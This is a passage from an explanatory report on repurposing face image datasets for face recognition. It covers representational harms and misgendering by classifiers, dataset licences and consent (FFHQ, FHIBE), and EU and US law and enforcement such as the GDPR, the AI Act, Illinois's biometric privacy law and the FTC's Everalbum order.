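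The size of the gap was even less reliable. Geradts measured it with likelihood ratios, which are used in court to express how many times more probable a similarity score is if two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Converting scores to ratios the same way for everyone overstated the evidence against people in the most affected groups by about a factor of two on stills and video, and understated the evidence against Europeans. The distortion differed more than fivefold between the extremes. With the second generator, the spread was about half as large on a logarithmic scale.

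Geradts also used generated faces to correct scores. The method compares each picture with 600 generated faces of mixed origin, then lowers the picture's scores if it tends to resemble strangers. It needs no group labels. On real photographs degraded to security-camera quality, it cut the ratio of the highest group's false match rate to the lowest group's from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.8.

A variant that uses only the 100 most similar faces did slightly better on that measure but failed on real surveillance images, where it produced evidence for a match in 4% to 7% of pairs showing different people. Geradts recommends that any test with generated faces include at least one set of real faces and a second generator.

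## What is the representational harm, and whom does it fall on?

Representational harm lies in how a dataset, or software trained on it, portrays people. It is harder to count than false matches, which testers can tally and compare between groups. Because a recogniser outputs only a similarity score, which doesn't portray anyone, the representational harm when developers repurpose a face dataset comes mostly from the choice of faces, the labels on them, and the classifiers and generators trained on both.

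### Losing an opportunity and losing standing

Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. As Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, allocative harm unfairly deprives people in a group of something important, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm changes what people believe about a group, and so its standing in society. One of their examples is a search engine that returned pornographic websites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Those results harm Black girls who have never used the search engine, and none of them has lost anything specific that a court could give back.

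A wrongful arrest is a clear case of allocative harm. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the check. He is suing the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His complaint says the department's policy allowed such matches only as investigative leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that the police can't arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

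Osorio lost his freedom regardless of which photographs the software was trained on, but no public evidence ties this match to a repurposed dataset, and one false match can't show that the software was biased.

Crawford argued in a 2017 keynote, reported in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), that biases which cause representational harm are at the root of all allocative harm. This is only partly convincing for recognisers. If a training set contains very few Vietnamese women, they are largely missing from its picture of what people look like, and the recogniser may also confuse them with each other. Both harms then come from the shortage of images, and neither causes the other. Facial analysis fits Crawford's argument better, because software that recognises only two genders can lock a non-binary person out of a building.

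### The categories of representational harm

Katzman and colleagues studied software that tags pictures with descriptive words and identified four types of representational harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, used an earlier version of their scheme and listed six types.

| Type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treating a social group as natural and fixed | Software that assigns one of two genders from a face |
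| Stereotyping | Repeating over-general beliefs about a group | The tag "nurse" on pictures of female doctors |
| Demeaning | Treating a group as less worthy of respect | The tag "gorillas" on a picture of Black people |
| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group or what belongs to its identity | No "person" tag on people wearing hijabs |
| Alienating | Ignoring that membership of a group matters to the scene | A suffragist march tagged only "people", "walking" and "street" |
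| Denying self-identification | Assigning people to groups without their involvement or consent | A non-binary person labelled as a man |

The 2023 version counts alienation as a kind of erasure. It sets apart denying self-identification as a harm to particular people that can lead to the other types. Representational harm in the strict sense falls on a whole group, including members who never encounter the software.

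### Who is missing from "faces"

Katzman and colleagues define erasure as a failure to apply the right tag, so their definition doesn't fit an unlabelled set of photographs. The 2022 review widened the definition to include groups that are systematically absent or under-represented. By that definition FFHQ might erase Black people, who made up 4% of a sample that Maluleke and colleagues had workers label. It is hard to say what share would be right, because a collection of Flickr photographs has no obvious population to match.

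The generator trained on FFHQ is a stronger case. At a truncation setting that makes its faces look more realistic, the sample of its output showed hundreds of supposedly typical human faces, none of them Black. The PULSE software, which used such a generator, went further by replacing a recognisable Black man, Barack Obama, with a white one.

A short list of categories can also erase people. When Huber and colleagues counted groups in FFHQ with a four-way classifier, people with Middle Eastern ancestry were counted in the other groups. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines erasure as presenting a social hierarchy as simpler, or its members as more alike, than they really are. The definition is for software that generates language, but a table with four racial groups does much the same thing. Diversity-washing can make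 the absence of people outside those groups harder to notice.

### Labels that other people assign

FFHQ came without gender or age labels, but derivatives such as FFHQ-Aging added both. In his audit *FFHQ Dataset*, Harvey objects to the gender labels, noting that critics have repeatedly called such labels outdated and easily abused. He also gives age counts from one derivative, which put 10,455 of the faces in the groups up to age 12. Thousands of young children therefore have a gender label that a person or program guessed from a photo their relatives had posted on Flickr.

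Some derivative datasets add personal labels to existing photographs. Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues found for three other datasets, four added gender labels, three added race or ethnicity, and two added further attributes such as attractiveness. These labels sort the people in the photographs into groups that strangers chose.

An annotator looks at a face and guesses a category, and the guess becomes harder to recognise as one each time someone reuses it. The dataset stores it as a single value, so any doubt or disagreement is lost. A developer then trains a classifier to reproduce the labels and measures its accuracy by how often it matches them. Other researchers use the classifier to label new images, as Karpukhin and colleagues did for *SynthFaces*. By then a "Middle Eastern" label looks like a measurement of the face, which is how the social group becomes reified.

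### "Attractive" as a fact about a face

Some of CelebA's 40 yes/no labels, such as "Eyeglasses", are easy to check, but "Attractive" records the annotator's taste, and "Big Nose" depends on what size of nose the annotator considers normal.

Katzman and colleagues explain how a label like this can demean a group. If software calls members of one group "beautiful" less often than others, it presents them as less worthy of esteem and reinforces narrow ideas about beauty. To show that CelebA does this, a researcher would have to compare how often different groups received the label. CelebA's own labels allow this comparison for gender but not for race, so the charge that the label demeans people of some races is plausible but hard to test on CelebA alone. The separate objection that no one can read attractiveness off a photograph doesn't depend on this comparison.

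Commercial products used similar words. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined the labels that computer vision services gave to Instagram photographs. Microsoft's service called a woman with long dark hair and heavy makeup "beautiful" and "pretty". Services often gave women feminine versions of neutral words, such as "actress" and "starlet", but rarely did the same for men. These labels may each be fair, but Katzman and colleagues point out that accurate words can still stereotype when women's pictures get words about looks and men's get words about jobs.

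### Misgendering

Scheuerman and colleagues also ran the best-known test of how gender classifiers treat transgender and non-binary people. They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts for words that people use for their own gender, and chose seven of those words that were common Instagram hashtags. For each hashtag they collected 350 clear, unfiltered photographs, each showing one face. They compared each photograph's hashtag with the labels from four commercial classifiers, counting "male" as correct for both #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for both #woman and #transwoman.

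| Share classified correctly | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the classifiers misclassified 29.5% of the #transman photographs, roughly 12 times their error rate for #man. The products could answer only "male" or "female", so they could not be right about the photographs in the last row, and that row is not a measurement.

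The errors also depended on each product's threshold between "female" and "male". Amazon's classifier leaned towards "female", since it was more accurate on #woman than on #man. It did fairly well on trans women but worst of the four products on trans men. Clarifai's leaned towards "male" and had the opposite pattern. Moving the threshold would therefore mostly shift errors from one group to the other.

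Scheuerman and colleagues suspected that the companies had trained on few or no trans people, but they couldn't see the training data, so this is an inference, as it was in Gender Shades. The hashtags are also imperfect evidence, because some men in the #man photographs may be trans, and people who post under #transman may look different from trans men who don't. The figures describe 2019 products and are weak evidence about current ones.

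Research on gender recognition helps explain why the products had only two answers. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers on the subject published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, 72.4% as something that can't change, and 60.3% as a matter of physical features. One team wrote of a face their system had tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes notes that they didn't consider that the person might be trans. *From language to algorithm* (2024) examined 50 papers on gender and face recognition. Seven considered trans and non-binary people, but these relied on questionable ideas, such as that gender transition follows a fixed path to an end point.

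Keyes cites research showing that people who are often misgendered expect rejection more and feel more stigmatised. It is reasonable to expect similar effects when software does this, though being misgendered by a person may feel different from being misgendered by a billboard, such as those some papers proposed to show cars to men and dresses to women. People have reported minding misclassification, including one quoted in the 2022 review who found it "frustrating having [classifiers] get integral parts of my identity wrong".

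When software controls access, the harm becomes allocative as well. Keyes describes proposals for bathrooms that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in, and warns that the operator might call the police. In 2018 many such products were only prototypes, but *Facing Identity* (2024) describes Giggle, a platform for women that analysed users' faces to decide whether they were women before letting them in. A woman whom the software rejected would have been both misgendered and denied access.

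Greater accuracy would reduce misgendering but not every representational harm. Katzman and colleagues use a classifier that appears to assign gender perfectly as an example of reification, because a person's gender can't be determined from appearance. The companies that cut their errors on darker-skinned women after Gender Shades made fewer insulting mistakes, but a product that could only answer "male" or "female" was still wrong about every non-binary person.

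### Generated people who change gender or race

Huber and colleagues found that pictures of the same made-up person in the SynFace training set often differ in apparent gender or ethnicity. This can't misgender anyone in the usual sense, because there is no real person whose identity the pictures contradict.

Muddled training data can still cause recognition errors, and therefore allocative harm. The case for representational harm is harder to make, because hardly anyone looks through 500,000 training pictures.

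The score that Huber and colleagues used to measure this consistency counts any change in apparent gender as a defect. It relies on the assumption Keyes found in most of the research, that gender cannot change. Photographs of a real person taken before and after a transition would lower the score. A developer who cleaned a dataset of real people by deleting every identity with mixed gender labels would remove some trans people from it.

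Generated datasets in which everyone's race and gender stay the same raise a different worry. When a developer asks for "a Latino Hispanic woman", the generator produces whatever its training data associated with those words. If the results are all variations on one look, the dataset stereotypes the group while appearing to include it.

### Three groups of people

*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) separates the people in the pictures from the people who read the captions. Repurposed face data calls for a slightly different division:

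- **The people pictured**, such as a family whose holiday photograph is in FFHQ. They may have a label they would reject and no idea that it exists.
- **The people the software judges**, such as Osorio or someone applying to join Giggle. Their photographs need not be in any training set.
- **The people its categories describe**, such as non-binary people in general. Two-gender labels lower their standing even if none of them is ever photographed or scanned.

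The three can have opposing interests. Adding photographs of an under-represented group could make the software more accurate for the members it is later used on, but those photographs have to come from other members, and IBM gathered pictures for Diversity in Faces without asking anyone's permission. Being left out can even protect people. Katzman and colleagues note that when software doesn't mark a group, its members are less visible and so less exposed to violence and surveillance.

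The same conflict arose over two datasets meant to make gender classifiers fairer. One was racially balanced and included pictures of LGBTQ people, and the other was "inclusive" of more genders. In VentureBeat's *Study describes facial recognition system designed to identify non binary people* (2020), Keyes called the project contradictory and dangerous because it sometimes treated gender as fixed and visible in a face. Its makers were trying to help the people the software classifies, but Keyes objected on behalf of everyone its categories describe, because software with an extra category still assigns people a gender and reports it to strangers.

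### Does an unused label harm anyone?

A developer could argue that labels in a training set harm nobody until someone uses them. For example, a team can train a recogniser on CelebA without using its "Attractive" label, and travellers who use that system at a border gate will not know the label exists.

Corvi and colleagues' framework gives this objection some support. They define representational harm as the effect in the world of software outputs that strengthen a harmful social hierarchy. By that definition, a column in a file that nobody opens does no representational harm. They also criticise earlier lists of such harms for mixing up what a system does with what happens to people as a result. On their account, people are denied self-identification as a result of a system assigning them to a group.

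Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, also define harm by its effects on people, but include effects on their thoughts and feelings. A photographer may be distressed to find her daughter in a dataset with a guessed age and gender, even though no software has used the labels. This view extends the harm only to people who find out about the labels.

Labels in face datasets seldom stay unused. CelebA and FFHQ-Aging include labels because their makers wanted to train models on them. The labels also affect researchers, who learn to treat gender as a yes/no question when nearly every dataset in their field has a "Male" column. The 58 papers Keyes reviewed are evidence that this happened, though they can't show how much was due to the datasets and how much to what the researchers already believed.

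Labels also create a risk before anyone uses them. Peng and colleagues warn that annotating sensitive attributes can enable research on classifying and identifying people by those attributes. An ethnic label attached to an identifiable face could help someone search for members of a minority, and whoever added the label cannot control copies of it.

The objection therefore holds against the narrow claim that the "Attractive" label damages the recogniser trained on CelebA. It doesn't excuse adding or publishing the label, and it doesn't address erasure through the choice of faces, because that choice affects every model trained on the photographs.

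### Measuring bias without categories

Nobody can find demographic bias without sorting people into groups. NIST could compare false match rates because it had each person's country of birth. If researchers deleted every label for race and gender, the unequal errors would remain, but no one could show them.

Katzman and colleagues describe a conflict between removing labels so that software doesn't reify groups and adding accurate labels so that it doesn't erase them. They don't think there is a general answer. A social media platform might sensibly drop certain tags to avoid stereotyping, but software that describes pictures to blind people might do more harm by leaving them out.

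Even researchers who criticise the categories have to use them. Scheuerman and colleagues grouped trans men with other men as "male" to score the classifiers, and acknowledged the problem with this. Gender Shades replaced race with skin type but kept two genders.

Some ways of measuring bias do less harm than others. People can state their own ethnicity, as the volunteers in the British police test did. This is practical for a test set of a few hundred people, but not for millions of web photographs whose subjects nobody can contact. Auditors can also keep the labels private. Scheuerman and colleagues, who had taken Instagram photographs for a purpose their owners hadn't chosen, collected no usernames, avoided services such as Face++ that reserved the right to reuse submitted pictures, and deleted their dataset after the analysis. Deletion protected the people pictured, but it means that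 nobody can test today's products on the same photographs.

Software can more easily let people state their own gender when they are its users. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that attempts to repair gender classifiers have neglected the relationship between the classifier and the user, and that gender is a matter of self-identification. That approach depends on being able to ask people, and those in a training set usually don't know that their gender is being labeled.

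The argument for categories is weakest in training, since a recogniser needs only labels showing which pictures are of the same person. But some methods that reduce unequal errors also need group labels. Linghu and colleagues used them to push similar faces apart, and every balanced dataset depends on them. Developers have to label people by race to use these methods, but they can at least keep the labels out of the published files and avoid presenting them as facts about the people in the pictures.

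## Can documentation, licences or law keep a dataset to its purpose?

Documentation, licences and law can only partly keep a dataset to its purpose. A dataset's makers can state what the photographs are for, set conditions on their use, or ask the people pictured to agree to particular uses. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have added further duties. These measures have changed how some companies collect face images, but they have much less effect on someone who builds a recognition system from a copy of the dataset, a downloaded model or images from a generator.

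### Writing down what a dataset is for

In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they built it, who is in it, how they collected it and who maintains it. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* by Hutiri and Hoag (2025), which describes a set of photographs that Sony AI collected for testing computer vision systems, lists tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. These include training models, identifying the people pictured and testing tools for law enforcement.

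Dataset makers usually write a datasheet after they have collected the data. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, warn that documentation written this late can be "manipulated to fit the narrative of the collected data". They recommend writing a purpose statement before collection starts, covering the motivation, the intended mix of people, the permitted uses and the intended users. Other researchers could then review the statement before any data is collected, much as some journals review a study's plan before the experiment.

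A purpose statement would have helped only a little with FFHQ, because NVIDIA's reason for collecting the pictures was clear from the start. The trouble came from what other people might do with them. An early statement against face recognition would at least have accompanied every copy, but NVIDIA added its notice about three years after the release.

Andrews and colleagues also advise against repurposing datasets at all, but they are writing about fairness research. Researchers in that field often use datasets that lack the labels they need, then guess people's race or gender from the pictures. Only eight of 28 computer vision datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021 were built with fairness in mind.

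Dataset makers rarely know who is using their data, whatever the datasheet says. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. The interviewees said they had no way to track users and relied on citations in academic papers instead, but a paper may cite a dataset for its ideas without using the data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that usage policies are impractical to enforce without knowing who the users are.

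### What a licence covers

A licence is more binding than a notice because it sets conditions on the permission to use the work. NVIDIA released FFHQ under a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial use if users credit the researchers, state any changes and share derivative works under the same licence. None of these conditions concerns face recognition. NVIDIA's request not to use the dataset for that purpose appears separately in the documentation, so it's doubtful that a university researcher who ignored it would be breaking the licence.

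The photographs in FFHQ also have their own licences, which the people who posted them chose. These licences cover copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, so a photographer can let everyone copy a picture of a wedding guest without the guest's agreement. Andrews and colleagues call the common confusion about this the "Creative Commons loophole".

Licences are also weak at controlling indirect uses of a dataset. Peng and colleagues found it unclear whether limits on a dataset extend to a model trained on it, and it is also unclear whether they cover an image generator trained on it or the pictures it produces. Withdrawing a dataset does not remove existing copies, and hundreds of papers have used datasets after their withdrawal.

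### FHIBE and consent for stated uses

Sony AI tried to set a dataset's purpose in advance with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in 2025. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. According to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, the photographs come from 81 jurisdictions, and the people in them agreed to take part, received at least the local minimum wage and described their own ancestry, age and pronouns. Several of FHIBE's makers had worked with Andrews on the recommendations for collecting data responsibly.

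Hutiri and Hoag put the cost of collecting FHIBE's images with consent at about $308,500, plus about $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and the data platform. These figures exclude the work of 25 staff. At the collection cost of about $30 a picture, a consented set as large as CASIA-WebFace would cost roughly $15 million to collect. FHIBE is a test set, and its terms forbid training anything on it except tools for detecting or reducing bias.

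Developers can use FHIBE to test face verification, among other tasks. Sony's researchers reported that some models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns. They traced this to greater variety in those people's hairstyles, using details that scraped datasets seldom record. Their finding fits earlier evidence that hair accounts for part of the gender gap in recognition.

Sony's dataset is too small to measure very low false match rates within each group. Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, which would put about 40 people in each. Forty people make 780 different pairs, or about 28,000 comparisons if each person has six pictures. At a false match rate of 1 in 33,000, which NIST used in one of its examples, a tester would expect fewer than one false match per group. Testers would have to merge groups to measure rates this low. The final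 dataset also had fewer older people and more younger people than planned.

FHIBE's terms rule out some of the tests that matter most to the public, including evaluations of tools for law enforcement and of certain high-risk applications in areas such as immigration. A police force therefore couldn't test its recogniser on FHIBE and would have to recruit its own volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did in Britain. To keep its promise to the people pictured, Sony has to refuse some uses that might protect others.

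Volunteers can withdraw from Sony's dataset at any time. Sony promises to handle requests within 30 days, replace the pictures, release a new version and email every user to ask them to delete the old one. It can contact users because they must register and state their intended use. The volunteers accepted that withdrawing wouldn't affect software that others had already developed from their data.

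In October 2026 Sony recalled the entire dataset. Sony's *Fair Human-centric Image Benchmark Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended all earlier licences, told users to delete every copy and moved downloads to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Microsoft and the makers of DukeMTMC had never asked anyone to stop using their datasets. It's too early to know how many users complied with Sony's request, and because Sony doesn't monitor how they use the files, it largely has to trust them to delete their copies.

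### Purpose limitation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, includes a principle called purpose limitation. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not go on to process it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6 lists what to consider when judging compatibility without fresh consent:

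- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the organisation collected the data
- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards, such as encryption

Someone who posts a wedding picture for friends would hardly expect it to help train a face recognition system, so training on it looks like an incompatible use. But Article 5 of the GDPR treats further use for scientific research as compatible if researchers apply suitable safeguards, and much of the reuse of face datasets is for research. A company building a product would find it much harder to rely on this exception.

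The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, but under recital 51 a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that allow a particular person to be identified or authenticated. Andrews and colleagues describe the rules too broadly when they write that any image containing a face counts and that using it requires consent. Training a recogniser on named people probably meets the recital's test, but training a generator on unlabelled Flickr faces probably doesn't, so the stricter rules are weakest on the easiest route from FFHQ to a recogniser.

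The GDPR also gives people a right to withdraw consent and, in some cases, to have their data erased. People have to know about a dataset to use these rights. FFHQ's makers never told the people pictured, and Andrews and colleagues call its opt-out "hollow" for that reason.

The GDPR's purpose limitation applies to information about an identifiable person, so it can cover training a generator on real faces. But a generated face that resembles nobody in particular isn't personal data, and a developer who downloads only the generated images may have no duty under the GDPR to the people whose photographs were used to train the generator.

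### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

The EU's AI Act bans companies from marketing or using AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping", meaning the indiscriminate collection of face pictures from websites or security cameras, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes it as consistent with earlier decisions under the GDPR.

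The ban covers systems that build a database. As worded, it doesn't cover a developer who trains a recogniser on a copy of an existing scraped collection, such as MegaFace, although the GDPR might.

In its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission interprets the ban as not covering databases of faces used to train or test models, provided that nobody identifies the people in them. It also excludes systems that collect large numbers of faces to build models that generate fictitious people, because such systems don't lead to the recognition of real people.

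That reasoning fails when the fictitious people become training data for a recogniser. SynFace, for example, was trained to recognise real people using faces generated by a model that had itself been trained on FFHQ. A developer could scrape millions of faces, train a generator on them and then train a recogniser on its output, and each step alone might fall outside the ban. Nobody has tested this reading in court, and a regulator could treat the steps as a single project.

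Summaries of the guidelines suggest a stricter approach in other cases. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, from the law firm CMS, lists companies that collect millions of social media photographs without consent to train face recognition models as an example of what the ban covers. *The EU AI Act's Ban on Facial Image Scraping*, from the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, reports that the ban can cover a database with other purposes if someone could use it for face recognition. Taken literally, this would cover many general collections of faces. The exclusion for training data where nobody is identified supports a narrower reading, so the status of a new dataset like FFHQ would depend on which passage a regulator gave more weight.

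### A duty to record the original purpose

Article 10 of the AI Act addresses repurposing more directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for handling training, validation and test data. These practices must cover where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases.

This duty hasn't started yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

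Once it applies, the rule will cover systems that identify people at a distance by searching a gallery, such as those the police use. The Act excludes systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be, like a phone's face lock. It also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

Recording a dataset's purpose doesn't oblige a developer to keep to it. A developer could write "collected to train image generators" and then use the photographs for face recognition, provided the use was otherwise lawful. The record should still help a regulator ask the developer to justify the change of use, and auditors currently have nothing like it. It may help less with generated faces, because Article 10 doesn't specify whether a developer must trace them back to the photographs used to train the generator.

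The 2026 amendment also widens the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier to use labels for race or ethnicity, which developers need to measure unequal errors but which the GDPR otherwise tightly restricts.

### Illinois and Diversity in Faces

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much of the litigation over face datasets has relied on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The act requires a company to get a person's written permission before collecting a scan of their face geometry, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Andrews and colleagues note that it protects people even when their photographs are publicly available, and applies whether or not the scan can identify anyone.

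FFHQ includes 68 landmark points measured on each face, and Andrews and colleagues warn that predicting such points could violate the Illinois law. If a court agreed, the law would apply to a synthesis dataset like FFHQ before anyone used it for recognition. FFHQ hasn't led to such a ruling.

In the best-known case, Steven Vance, an Illinois resident, sued IBM in 2020 over Diversity in Faces, its set of annotated Flickr photographs, which included pictures of his. In September 2020 the judge refused IBM's request to throw out the case. At that stage a court assumes that the claims are true and decides only whether they could succeed. Whitney and Norman therefore seem to overstate the decision when they write that the court affirmed that IBM had violated the law.

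Vance also sued companies that had downloaded the dataset, and these cases are more relevant to repurposing. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because the Illinois law doesn't apply to conduct mainly outside the state. The rulings suggest that a person from Illinois has a better chance against the company that scanned their face than against companies that later obtained the data outside Illinois.

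### The photo app that trained a recogniser

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, acted against Everalbum, whose app Ever stored users' photos online. About 12 million people had installed it. The FTC's *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* describes a feature called Friends, which grouped each user's photos by face and let the user label the groups with names such as "Jane" or "Mom".

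Those labels gave Everalbum many pictures of the same person marked as one identity, which FFHQ lacks. Between 2017 and 2019 the company combined millions of users' face images with public datasets to make four training sets. It selected people with a minimum number of tagged pictures and left out blurry or tiny faces.

| Training set | App users whose pictures Everalbum left out | What happened to the resulting software |
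|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | No exclusion by location | Discarded after testing |
| April 2018 | People in the United States and the EU | Discarded after testing |
| June 2018 | People in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Submitted to NIST for accuracy tests |
| August 2019 | Anyone who hadn't switched face recognition on | Used in the app and sold to businesses as Paravision |

The third row is some evidence that strict laws change behaviour. Everalbum also gave people in those places a choice about face recognition in May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect, and made everyone else wait until April 2019. Sony later excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California from FHIBE. Its datasheet gives no reason, but the overlap suggests that companies respond to these laws partly by leaving out the people the laws protect, who gain privacy but lose representation in the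 data.

Even the users in the last row had agreed only to let Ever use face recognition to create albums of them and their friends. The message they saw didn't mention training software for sale to other companies, and their friends were never asked. Of about 300,000 users who answered, a quarter turned the feature off.

The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about whether they controlled face recognition, and of keeping photographs it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. It did not allege in either count that training on family photographs was itself illegal. A company that had made no such promises would have been harder to challenge on these grounds.

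The FTC's penalty went further than its accusations, requiring Everalbum to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, the embeddings of users who hadn't given express consent, and any face recognition models developed with users' pictures. The order covers models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information, so it includes those trained on a mix of users' pictures and public datasets. The FTC approved the settlement by four votes to none after a public comment period. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*.

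Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces orders of this kind to 2019, when the FTC told the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' information. Whitney and Norman list later cases against Amazon's Ring, Rite Aid and the diet app Kurbo. They argue that losing a model deters companies more than a small fine does, since models are often their most valuable property.

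The National Law Review reported that Paravision's newer model used none of the data collected from Everalbum's app users, so the company may have given up only software it had already replaced. The order also did nothing for the people in the public datasets. Their faces had trained the same models, but Everalbum had made them no promise that could be enforced.

### Whose photographs are behind a generated face?

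Whitney and Norman argue that generated faces could undermine this kind of enforcement. To order a company to delete a model, the FTC has to show which data the company collected improperly and which models were trained on it. This already requires good internal records, which many companies lack. When a model is trained on generated faces, the link to the original photographs may be lost unless somebody has recorded which ones were used to train the generator.

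Rite Aid's face recognition system was trained on shop camera footage of people who hadn't consented. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted because the system wrongly flagged shoppers, but it could also have objected to the use of that footage. If Rite Aid had trained the system on generated faces instead, the FTC could have acted only on the harm the system did, so it would have had to wait until someone was harmed.

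People also can't withdraw consent, ask for erasure or take part in decisions about data if nobody can tell that their photographs were used. Whitney and Norman extend this concern to faces built from 3D scans, since the people scanned may not have understood how widely the results would spread.

This argument is strongest against datasets whose history nobody wrote down. The order against Everalbum covered models built even partly from users' data, so it would probably have covered a generator trained on their pictures. It is much less certain that it would have covered a recogniser trained on that generator's faces. But derivative datasets of real photographs already lose their history in the same way, as happened to the pictures that went from Flickr through MegaFace to DiveFace, and better records would help in both cases.

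Supporters of generated data reply that it spares people from being pictured at all. This argument has some merit. Anyone who downloaded a recognition dataset like MS-Celeb-1M could look through its photographs of real people. A generator trained on 70,000 unlabelled faces can produce images of as many fictitious people as a developer wants, without the developer publishing any photographs.

Training on generated faces reduces the number of people whose photographs developers need, but today's systems still rely on real photographs. Some generators were trained on the people pictured in FFHQ, and generators can reproduce pictures they have memorised. SFace needed photographs of celebrities, and other generated datasets depend on a recogniser trained on real people. Using generated faces may also make it harder to find the people whose photographs were used.

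Whitney and Norman accept that synthetic data can be responsible if its makers start from photographs that people agreed to provide for that purpose, or if the communities concerned generate it themselves. FHIBE's photographs can't be used this way, because its terms prohibit training a generator on them.
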